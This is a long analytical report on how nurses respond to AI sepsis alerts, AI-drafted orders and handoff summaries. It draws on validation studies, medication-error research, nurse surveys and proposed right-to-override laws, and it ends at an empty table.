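Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have sepsis. An alert has a sensitivity of 80%, which means it flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis, and a specificity of 85%, which means it stays silent for 85% of those who don't. Among 2,000 patients, the results would be:

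| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 285 | 365 |
| No alert | 20 | 1,615 | 1,635 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 365 alerts are correct, which gives the alert a positive predictive value of about 22%. The value is low because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. On a ward where only 1% of patients have sepsis, the same alert would be correct about 5% of the time.

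A nurse who doubted every alert without looking at the patient would therefore be right 78% of the time, but she would wrongly doubt the alerts for 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis. A patient with an alert is about 18 times as likely to have sepsis as a patient without one (22% versus 1.2%), so an alert is a good reason to check the patient.

Examining patients before calling the physician can greatly increase the share of calls that are about sepsis. Suppose nurses examine all 365 patients and correctly clear 70% of the false alerts, but also wrongly clear 10% of the true ones. They would pass on 72 true alerts and about 86 false ones, so 46% of the calls would be about sepsis, and the physician would get fewer than half as many calls as if nurses passed on every alert. However, nurses would also have cleared eight patients with sepsis, and the harm to those patients would depend on how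 soon someone examined them again.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test on data the developer had not used. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About 12% of its alerts were correct.

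Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for its AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random one without it (0.5 for random guessing).

Some of the model's good results came from predictions made too late to be useful. Its first version used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it performed better after a physician had begun treatment. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but 63% of the time on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

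Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

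| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts per case caught in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version of the sepsis alert performed better than the first at every site. With the first version, 7% to 14% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Roughly three-quarters or more of the patients flagged by the second version still did not have it.

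The last row is closer to what a nurse experiences. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts, and most are not followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours after the first alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. They suggest using bedside nurse screens or team huddles to identify the true alerts.

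The absence of an alert can also mislead nurses. The model's second version cannot score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count has come back. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that gap, and the researchers had to exclude them from the accuracy figures. A nurse who was reassured by seeing no alert would be making an omission error with a patient the model had not properly assessed.

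The figures may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a physician to do both can help the patient meet that definition, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version was introduced, which makes the bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

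Nurses also contribute to the score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists their charted assessments among the second version's inputs. If a nurse charts that a patient is newly confused and the score then rises, the alert may partly reflect her own observation, so it should not count as fully independent evidence.

Epic defends its model in a Scientific American article held in the AI Incident Database, saying that studies in clinical settings found it improved outcomes. One small randomised project at a single center found that patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff received the original model's alerts. A poor alert can still help if it makes someone look at the right patient sooner. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the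 first.

### TREWS and alerts that clinicians confirmed

Johns Hopkins researchers built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with advice from the clinicians who would use it. At the clinicians' request, the version in one hospital sent alerts only after a sign of organ damage appeared, which meant fewer false alarms but somewhat less warning time.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports two years of data from five hospitals. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, just over half of them within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. That figure is not directly comparable with Epic's because it depends on clinicians' opinions rather than fixed criteria.

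In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on patients with sepsis who had a TREWS alert. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. But prompt confirmation was not randomly assigned. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has typical signs of sepsis or because the unit is quiet that night, and either could improve the patient's chances regardless of the software.

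Studies of other alert systems have found similar results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. Hospitals often retrain staff when they introduce an alert, so the retraining may explain part of the difference. A randomised trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, gives firmer evidence on the speed of treatment. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

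### When a nurse decides whether to pass on an alert

At two emergency departments in San Diego, sepsis alerts from a model called COMPOSER go to the nurse first. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and would see an alert only with that patient's chart open, whereas nurses open charts all the time. COMPOSER can label a patient "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction when the data look unlike anything in its training.

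The nurse chooses a response on the screen. From December 2022 to April 2023, nurses answered about 55% of alerts by saying they would notify the physician immediately, and closed only 5.9% without answering. By contrast, the October 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Workload may explain much of the difference, since the San Diego nurses each received fewer than two alerts a month.

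Boussina and colleagues estimate that the system reduced deaths among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths in five months. The actual death rate fell by less, from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% after it. The estimate instead compares the 9.5% with a statistical forecast that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The improvement was significant at one hospital but not at the other, and the study can't separate the model's effect from that of the nurses' decisions.

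Boussina and colleagues' study is one of the few to show what may happen when a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert. They calculated how long an 80-year-old man with sepsis would wait for antibiotics. The expected wait was 14.5 hours from his first assessment if the nurse had answered "No Infection Suspected", and 7.7 hours if she had said she would notify the physician.

Her answer may not have caused the whole delay. Patients without an obvious infection would probably have waited longer anyway, because the physician would also have had trouble recognising it. The estimates are also imprecise, and the published analysis doesn't directly test the difference between these two answers.

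### How often an override is right

The San Diego analysis of waiting times included only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so every "No Infection Suspected" in it was wrong in hindsight. The analysis cannot show how often nurses gave that answer correctly. Clinicians did not confirm 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, but that rate alone does not show how many of those patients later proved to have sepsis.

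Researchers have studied overrides of older, rule-based drug alerts more directly, by having reviewers read the chart and judge each decision. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode about half of their alerts and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. Because the study covered prescribers responding to allergy and interaction warnings, its results are a poor guide to how nurses respond to AI.

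Any such percentage should be compared with chance. In the worked example, 78% of alerts are false, so a nurse who dismissed alerts at random would be right in 78% of her dismissals. The nurses who examined every patient would be right in 96% of theirs. If a hospital found that 80% of its overrides of this alert were appropriate, that would show almost no skill.

The judgement also depends on whether the reviewer knows what happened later. A nurse may have good grounds to dismiss an alert at noon for a patient who develops sepsis at midnight. Reviewers who know about the sepsis are more likely to blame her than reviewers who see only the noon chart.

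### Sepsis Watch at Duke

At Duke University Hospital, nurses from the rapid response team, rather than bedside nurses, acted as intermediaries between a sepsis model and physicians. The program began on November 5, 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. The nurses monitored emergency department patients on a tablet from elsewhere in the hospital. The model updated its estimates every hour and gave each patient a colored card: black for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk.

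For a black or red card, the nurse read the patient's chart and called the attending physician in the emergency department. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse followed up to make sure the team ordered and completed the tests and treatment. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk. Nurses could therefore have made around 20 calls a day to physicians who were already busy.

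For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. The nurses mostly didn't know the physicians they called and had never seen the patients they called about. They learned to group several patients into one call and to avoid calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. One mentioned something from the chart to show that this was "not like, a cold call."

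The physicians had mixed feelings. They said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person, but every call interrupted them and some added nothing new. One complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later, because the model weighted cultures so heavily. At first, some also feared a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat a patient the nurse had called about. When physicians asked why a patient was high risk, the nurse often couldn't tell them, because the model's output didn't include reasons.

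The nurses rarely pressed a disagreement. One said that if the physicians weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them," because they knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Another thought a physician would react badly to being told to start antibiotics by a nurse they had no working relationship with. Deferring to someone who has examined the patient is often sensible, but it left the Duke nurses better placed to filter out the model's false alarms than to correct a physician who wrongly dismissed a true one. By contrast, Hart, who refused the fluids in Nevada, had examined his patient himself.

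Having a nurse relay the alert also took time. Nurses sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to phone the physician, which shortened the early warning. A physician in the middle of a resuscitation might be unreachable for an hour or two. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of the same program, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' tact and timing "repair work", the effort needed to mend working relationships that a new technology has disrupted. They argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, quoting STAT News, adds that the work took a toll on the nurses' well-being. A hospital that copies the arrangement should budget for this labor as well as the software.

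Four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to develop the program, which may have made the accounts more favorable to it. Interviews also can't show how often a call changed a patient's treatment, or how often it would have been better for the nurse to argue.

### Medication errors that nurses intercept

The most detailed count of who catches wrong drug orders is more than thirty years old. For *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Leape, Bates and colleagues studied 11 units in two Boston hospitals from February to July 1993 and found 334 errors that had harmed a patient or could have.

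| Stage | Errors | Caught before reaching the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Physician orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Pharmacy dispenses it | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Nurse gives it | 126 | 2 (2%) |

Nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors, and pharmacists caught the other eight. Across all stages, nurses made 86% of the interceptions, but they caught a much smaller share of all errors. They stopped 42% of the physicians' errors (55 of 130). Of the 67 ordering errors that nobody stopped, 41 injured a patient.

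Staff were best at catching wrong doses, intercepting 35 of the 50 that physicians ordered. They did less well with errors they could catch only by knowing something about the patient. Nurses stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients. The bottom row of the table shows how exposed nurses are to their own errors, since almost nobody checks their work.

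The researchers' method of finding errors probably favored nurses. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), the companion paper, reports that investigators asked nurses and pharmacists to report incidents and had other nurses read every chart. If a physician noticed her own mistake and rewrote the order, the error might have gone undetected. Most of the faulty orders were handwritten, and only about 12% came through a computer. Ordering software has since removed illegible handwriting, so the remaining wrong orders may look more plausible.

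Other counts vary widely. In *The Extent of Medication Errors During Hajj*, a ten-day Saudi study from July 2022, pharmacists identified 77% of 43 errors and nurses reported 23%. More than half of those errors were in the outpatient department, where a nurse may never handle the drug. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, from 2020, cites earlier research in which nurses intercepted up to 18 errors per 1,000 patient days. At that rate, nurses on a full 30-bed ward would intercept about one error every two days. In the same research, estimates for critical care nurses range from two per shift to one per week. Skill alone can't explain a gap that wide, so researchers evidently disagree about what to count.

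Nurses also catch errors that software has introduced. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a 2024 interview study in an Australian health district, staff said that pharmacists found these errors when reviewing orders and nurses found them when checking drugs before giving them. Some said this was hard for nurses, who had to work out what the prescriber had meant from what the system had recorded. An order drafted by AI may be even harder to check, because the prescriber may never have had a dose in mind.

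### Why the counts are too low

A nurse who spots a wrong dose can phone the resident and get a new order in three minutes. An incident report would take longer, and the patient is unharmed, so hospitals never learn of many intercepted errors. Fear may also keep some nurses from reporting. In *Attempting to protect self and patient*, Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani (2023) interviewed 20 intensive-care nurses and managers in Iran about how they recover from errors, and found that nurses worried about their own standing as well as the patient.

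Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. *Enhancing Interprofessional Team Performance to Prevent Medication Errors in Emergency Care* reports that prescribing near misses in one emergency department rose from 113 to 151 over comparable three-month periods after staff trained together. Physicians may have made more mistakes, or their colleagues may have caught or recorded more of them, and any of these would raise the count.

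An independent audit can distinguish between these possibilities. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and Merchant, 2024) compared the errors that auditors found in 7,785 patient records at two Australian children's hospitals with those that staff had detected and reported. A hospital could do the same for AI-generated orders if its records kept the software's original draft alongside the order the prescriber signed and the dose the nurse gave.

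Even a complete count of intercepted errors would not show how much harm the nurse had prevented. If she had missed the wrong dose, a pharmacist might have caught it a minute later, or the patient might have tolerated it. No hospital would remove the nurse's check from half its patients to measure the difference. The audit can at least show how many wrong orders she missed. Hospitals need this number most, and a count of interceptions does not include it.

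### AI-written summaries at a children's hospital

Nurses have begun to test written AI output as well as alerts. At Children's Health in Dallas, surgeons use an AI tool that turns their notes into a summary for the intensive care nurses who receive the child. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) describes a review that two of the hospital's nurse leaders, Lindsey Patto and Brennan Lewis, presented at a conference on October 29, 2026. Their team evaluated 117 summaries on nine qualities.

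Nurses rated the AI versions higher than the surgeons' own on seven of the nine measures, including thoroughness, usefulness and clarity, partly because the tool replaced abbreviations with plain English. The two exceptions were accuracy and being up to date. Patto also said that some passages made the nurse stop and wonder whether the surgeon had intended what was written.

Those two exceptions matter most for a wrong order. A summary that lists the morning's dose after the surgeon changed it at noon is dangerous however well it reads, and a nurse may be less inclined to check a clear summary than a surgeon's terse note with an odd abbreviation, which prompts a question. The nurses could probably tell which version was which because only one spelled everything out, and that may have influenced their ratings. The review measured the quality of the summaries, not whether nurses caught the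 mistakes or whether the children did better.

Published research on more independent software has similar gaps. In the 28 reports that El Arab and colleagues reviewed up to September 2026, researchers mostly measured technical performance, communication and ease of use. They didn't establish lasting benefits for patients or show that the software reduced nurses' total work, including checking and correcting its output. The robot studies didn't involve nurses or patients.

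El Arab and colleagues excluded conference abstracts and unpublished reports from their review, so an internal hospital review like the one in Dallas would not have qualified. Hospitals may know more about their tools than journals have published. El Arab and colleagues recommend that future researchers follow the path from the software's output through checking, correction and escalation to the patient's outcome.

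## Surveys and interviews with nurses

Hospital logs can show that a nurse dismissed an alert, but they rarely show what she thought of it or whether she felt free to refuse. Researchers can learn this from surveys and interviews. Between 2024 and 2026, many nurses said they doubted AI's accuracy, and many of the same nurses expected it to help them. The results vary widely depending on who asked and how they worded the question, and very few questions were about wrong orders.

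### The union's survey

Nurses' advocates most often quote a survey by National Nurses United, the union whose magazine published Beebe's and Mitchell's complaints about alerts. More than 2,300 registered nurses, all union members, responded between January 18 and March 4, 2024. Sixty percent disagreed with a statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

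That statement is about the employer, so a nurse might disagree with it because she thinks the hospital buys software to save on staff, and still find the alerts useful. Michelle Mahon, a union official, blamed the pandemic for the result, saying that hospitals had understaffed their wards and run short of supplies long before they brought in new technology. The 60% therefore partly reflects nurses' opinions of hospital management.

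Half of the respondents to the union's survey said their employer uses an algorithm to score acuity (how ill a patient is) and predict how many hours of nursing the patient will need. Of these nurses, 69%, or roughly 800 people, said the scores did not match their own assessments. They make up about a third of everyone who responded. The figure doesn't separate nurses who disagree with an occasional score from those who disagree with most of them, and it can't show whether the nurses or the algorithm were right.

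An acuity score can affect how carefully nurses check orders, even though it is not itself an order. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union, said that scores are often too low, which leaves units with too few nurses. Those nurses then fall behind on their charting, and the algorithm depends on up-to-date charts. If she is right, low scores also leave nurses less time to check orders, for example by looking up a kidney result before giving a drug.

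About 12% of respondents said that a computer uses AI to generate their handoff reports, the summaries that one nurse gives the next at a shift change. Of the nurses with automated handoffs, 48%, or only about 130 people, said the reports did not match their own assessment. Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Michigan and another union vice president, had seen reports that didn't mention that a patient had Covid-19 or a severely weakened immune system. Omissions were also the most common kind of error in the AI scribes that Biro and colleagues tested. A nurse who doesn't know that a patient has a weak immune system has little reason to question an order that is unsafe for that patient.

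Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* describes the union as unusually hostile to AI for an American union. The union published the survey with a call for an immediate pause on AI in health care. The respondents were also members who chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for all nurses. The survey is better evidence that these problems occur in many hospitals than of how common they are.

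### Trust in other surveys

Organisations with a commercial interest in AI have also found doubts about it among nurses. *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises hospitals, reports a 2026 survey of more than 500 American nurses, whose most common concern was the accuracy of AI output. Incredible Health, a hiring company that sells AI products to hospitals, surveyed 2,240 American nurses for its *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026). Elsevier, a publisher that sells clinical reference software, polled 692 nurses as part of a survey covering 118 countries, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*.

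The website Nurse.org asked nurses whether they trust AI tools to support safe patient care where they work, and published the answers in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*. The article gives no sample size.

| Survey | Nurses | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United, January–March 2024 | Over 2,300 union members | Whether the employer will put patient safety first | 60% do not trust it to |
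| Elsevier, December 2025–February 2026 | 692, worldwide | AI tools in general | 42% find them trustworthy |
| Nurse.org, 2026 | Not stated | AI tools for safe care in their workplace | 22% trust them, nearly 40% distrust them, 39% are unsure |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Over 500, United States | Concerns about AI | 33% cite accuracy |
| Incredible Health, 2026 | 2,240, United States | Using AI output without checking it | 83% of users say it is rarely or only sometimes accurate enough |

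The last figure comes from EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, which reports the same survey. Nurses are right to check drug orders, though Incredible Health presents the need to check as an obstacle to saving time.

McKinsey's list of nurses' concerns puts accuracy first at 33%, lack of human interaction second at 18% and privacy third at 16%. It puts lack of knowledge about AI sixth at 22%, down from third at 36% in 2024. These figures can't all come from one ranking, because the sixth concern has a higher percentage than the second. The first three figures probably count each nurse's main concern, while the 22% and 36% count any concern in a nurse's top three. If so, more than a third of nurses may have accuracy among their top three concerns.

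Nurses who use AI trust it much more than those who don't. In the Nurse.org survey, 53% of users trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of non-users. Incredible Health found that 74% of nurses whose employers had consulted them on the choice of tools trusted AI, compared with 38% of those never consulted. The company concludes that involving nurses early builds trust. That may be true, but nurses who already like AI are also more likely to use it and to volunteer for the committee that chooses it. Greater trust helps a hospital that wants staff to adopt a tool, but nurses protect patients from the tool's errors only if they trust it less when it is wrong.

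### How many nurses use AI

*Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, reported that the share of nurses using AI daily had doubled to 32%. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) gives the same figure, but only for nurses who use AI several times a day, up from 16% in 2025. In that survey, 44% of nurses use generative AI (software that writes text or produces other content) at least once a day.

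The market research firm Ipsos ran that survey online from March 11 to 14, 2026, and only 152 of the respondents were nurses. Even in a random sample of that size, the 32% would have a margin of error of about seven points. The nurses came from online panels, whose members are probably more comfortable with software than the average nurse.

Other surveys report very different levels of AI use. Only 18% of nurses in the Wolters Kluwer survey never use generative AI at work, and 23% of those in McKinsey's survey said they don't use AI. In the Nurse.org survey, by contrast, 68% had not used AI at work in the past 30 days. Incredible Health found that 44% use AI, up from 15% a year earlier, and Elsevier found 41%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a US Census Bureau survey of 6,277 employed adults in March 2026, in which health care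 workers used AI less than people in other occupations. This result, from outside the industry, suggests caution about the higher figures.

Nurses may also not count the AI that matters most for orders, such as sepsis alerts. A nurse who receives these alerts on every shift might reasonably say she doesn't "use" AI, since she never asked it anything. In the Nurse.org survey, only 15% of intensive care nurses and 18% of emergency nurses reported using AI, although prediction alerts are common in large hospitals. The surveys mostly measure deliberate use, such as writing notes or looking up a drug, so they provide little evidence of how many nurses carry out AI-generated orders.

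### Whether nurses may override AI, and whom they tell

The union's survey included the questions most closely related to overrides. In facilities with devices that record images or sounds to assess patients, for example by scoring pain or measuring wounds, 29% of nurses said they could not change the software's assessment. In facilities with scores that predict a patient's risk or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgement.

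National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, an article in the union's magazine, restates the 29% as nurses who "could not override the system" when they disagreed with it. This wording omits that the figure applies only to certain facilities. It also changes the meaning, because a nurse who can't edit a risk score may still be free to disregard it. There are good reasons to stop staff from editing a model's output, since the hospital would no longer know what the model had predicted. Nurses need the right to decline the recommended action and a place to record why.

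Few clinicians know of a written policy on which responsibilities belong to them and which to AI tools. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 27% of doctors and nurses were aware of a published policy on generative AI where they worked, and 22% of those said their organisation had a policy dividing responsibilities in this way. That works out to about 6% of all the clinicians surveyed, or roughly 20 people. Other policies may exist, but nurses can't use them if they don't know about them. This lack of awareness makes misunderstandings likely, such as the one between Beebe and UC Davis, who gave different versions of the same override rule.

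The published results don't include whom nurses told when they disagreed with an AI output, or what happened next. The closest evidence is about their influence over which tools a hospital buys. In the Nurse.org survey, 19% said nurses have meaningful input, 40% said they don't and 41% weren't sure. In Elsevier's survey, 41% of nurses said their views are rarely or never reflected in decisions about AI, but only 19% of physicians thought nurses' views went unheard, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption*. (That article gives the total sample as 2,575, probably a typo for the 2,757 in TechTarget, which matches the sum of the nurses and physicians.) Physicians who overestimate how much say nurses have in choosing a tool may also overestimate how easily a nurse would call them about its output.

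### What nurses fear

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 70% of nurses and 77% of doctors were concerned about losing skill. One nurse in the Nurse.org survey described the danger for people entering the profession: "if your AI answer is wrong, how will YOU know?" Yet 73% of the doctors and nurses in the Wolters Kluwer survey were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without looking it up, and 77% said they verify AI output. Wolters Kluwer owns UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians use for such checks, so it benefits from a finding that they want to check.

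*AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% described behavioral tracking. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), nurses who advise patients by telephone said that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety. They spoke shortly before contract negotiations, in which monitoring was likely to be an issue.

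Monitoring could discourage overrides, because a nurse who believes the hospital times her calls and logs each refusal has a reason to accept the software's suggestion. But the 65% figure measures only nurses' reports of tracking. Testing the idea would require comparing how often nurses override wrong advice with and without tracking.

Incredible Health found that 37% of nurses who regularly used AI were less worried about losing their jobs than a year before. Among nurses who had only watched colleagues use AI, 12% were less worried and nearly half were more worried.

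### Focus groups and interviews

Wells and Park based their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute on focus groups with nurses, workshops, and industry and news sources. Their composite nurse, Susan, meets at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift and corrects AI-generated orders. A virtual nurse, whose name and location Susan never learns, tells her to check on a patient in another room. Susan also spends a week looking for someone with the authority to override the scheduling software but finds no one. Nurses with a concern are usually advised to ask the person responsible, but they can do so only if they can find that person.

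The report examines three products in detail: the scheduling tool Timpani, the patient monitor Oxevision and Epic's charting software. According to a news summary by Gelonghui (2026), a Chinese financial news service, some unionised nurses said Timpani, which the hospital company HCA Healthcare uses, had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. McKinsey, by contrast, cites HCA's AI scheduling as an example of good practice, saying it saves administrative time and matches nurses' skills to patients' needs. Both accounts could be accurate if the software saves managers time but gives some nurses bad schedules.

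AI Now's advocacy and this report's overlap with other sources limit what the report can add. The institute studies corporate power and campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio* describes its health research as "action-oriented". Wells and Park cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article about Hart and Beebe when they write that nurses often get no guidance about who is responsible for an AI error, so their statement should not count as independent confirmation of either source. Focus groups are good at revealing problems that nobody had thought to ask about, such as the anonymous virtual nurse, but they can't show how many nurses have those problems.

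Rossetti (2026) quotes milder views from clinical nurses in a more neutral setting, a national research project on nursing data. One was "cautiously optimistic". Another welcomed AI but wanted a built-in place for clinical judgement, because the nurse is the one who sees the patient. A third said that full automation without human involvement "really scares me". These are selected remarks on a slide, so they show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

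### The American Nurses Association's expert meeting

Experts convened by the American Nurses Association in April 2026 went further than most of these nurses. According to HIT Consultant's summary of the resulting report, nurses must be "the final authority in all care decisions", and systems whose workings nobody can see are incompatible with professional accountability. The report also calls AI literacy a basic expectation of the profession and lists five priority actions, including a practical guide called the Nursing AI Playbook.

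The claim to final authority makes more sense if it means that software should never overrule a nurse's refusal. It can't be literally true of orders, because a nurse can decline to give a drug but can't change the dose without a prescriber, and a prescriber can ask another nurse to give it. A rule against software overruling nurses would have settled the dispute between Hart and his charge nurse, at least until a physician arrived.

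The demand for explainable systems also conflicts with Stokes's 2022 statement of the association's position, which accepted that full transparency was unrealistic. If the association now strictly requires systems to be explainable, nurses should refuse to work with many sepsis alerts already in use. The planned guide will be more useful if it explains what nurses should do about alerts they can't inspect. An expert meeting represents considered professional opinion, but its members may spend more time on policy than on patient care.

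### Nurses who report benefits

Favorable opinions are common too. More than 80% of McKinsey's respondents thought AI could improve patient care at least somewhat, though only 16% expected a significant improvement. In *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, McKinsey's earlier survey with the American Nurses Foundation, 64% of respondents wanted more AI tools at work. Incredible Health reports that 86% of users were very or somewhat satisfied.

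Most of the benefits concern paperwork. Among AI users in the Nurse.org survey, 56% said it had cut the time they spend on documentation and administration. McKinsey describes a generative AI care plan at Mercy Health, introduced with the help of frontline nurses, that cut the time for end-of-shift notes by 83%. These savings appeal because documentation regularly takes nurses away from direct care, according to 86% of the 118 nurse managers surveyed in early 2026 for Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report*. A nurse who saves half an hour this way could spend it examining patients, though the benefit would be smaller if the notes were faster to write because nobody checked them.

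Nurse leaders who support AI often set the same condition as those who distrust it. UCLA Health's *AI tools are reducing burnout* is the hospital's own account of a pilot in which a few nurses test AI summaries. In it, staff stress that nurses should help shape the tools from the start. Michelle Collins, dean of nursing at Loyola University, told the Associated Press, in the version IBJ published, that even sophisticated technology misses signs such as odors and facial expressions. She added that people also make mistakes and that "it would be foolish to turn our back on this completely."

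Nurses can hold these opinions and still distrust AI-generated orders, since a nurse may be glad that software drafts her notes but not want it to choose a dose. According to EMARKETER, 37% of the nurses using AI in Incredible Health's survey used it for charting and 13% for clinical decision support.

A smaller group relies on AI for riskier work. About 10% of McKinsey's respondents were what it calls superusers. Of these, 77% used AI in managing medication and 70% used it for clinical decisions, compared with 27% and 20% of other nurses. There were only about 50 superusers in the sample, and they were less common in acute care hospitals (5%) than in physicians' practices (21%).

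### Why nurses who distrust AI still follow it

In the experiments, nurses accepted much of the wrong advice they received, which seems inconsistent with the survey finding that 22% trust AI for safe care. Part of the explanation is that surveys cover nurses' opinions of AI in general, or of their employers, whereas in the experiments, as at work, nurses had to decide about individual recommendations.

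If a nurse believes that an AI tool is wrong 20% of the time, she would say in a survey that its output isn't safe to use unchecked. But any single recommendation is still four times as likely to be right as wrong. If she has no time to check recommendations and can't tell which are wrong, she will do best by accepting them all. Her sincere distrust of the tool would then have no effect on what she does, and she would accept every wrong recommendation.

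The experiments support this explanation fairly well. Participants at Ohio State did not reliably tell wrong predictions from right ones, and in the German wound study, stated trust in AI made no significant difference to accuracy.

Pressure from rules and colleagues can't explain those results, because participants could reject the advice without being disciplined, but it can explain compliance on a ward. Beebe drew blood in response to an alert she was sure was wrong, so she wasn't acting out of trust in it. The union's findings on scores that nurses can't change suggest that others may also feel they have to comply, but the survey did not ask whether they acted against their own judgement.

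Hofling's telephone experiment suggests that nurses may also predict their own behavior badly. The 77% of clinicians who say they verify AI output may be describing what they do when they have time. A lack of time could plausibly lead them to skip the check, and half of the AI users in Incredible Health's survey said their last use had saved them little or no time. None of the surveys here compared what nurses said about checking with a record of what they checked.

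Differences between the people studied could also explain some of the gap. Union members who answer a survey on AI may be more skeptical than the students and paid online participants in the experiments. A hospital that runs simulations with wrong AI-drafted doses could ask the nurses taking part a few weeks beforehand how much they trust the tool, then check whether their answers predict who catches the error.

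## Laws and bills on overriding AI

Beebe drew her patient's blood partly because she believed the hospital could discipline her for ignoring the alert. Lawmakers in Washington, California and Illinois have drafted protections for nurses in her position. The drafts also cover what hospitals must tell staff about AI tools, what nurses must write down, and who pays when a nurse fails to catch the software's mistake.

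The broadest text is the US Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would add rules on AI to the state's Nurse Practice Act. In California, the nurses' union backed two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the fairly general AB 1979 and vetoed the more specific AB 2575. The bill-tracking page *AB 2575* (GovBuddy, 2026) reproduces the vetoed bill's final wording.

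| Text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
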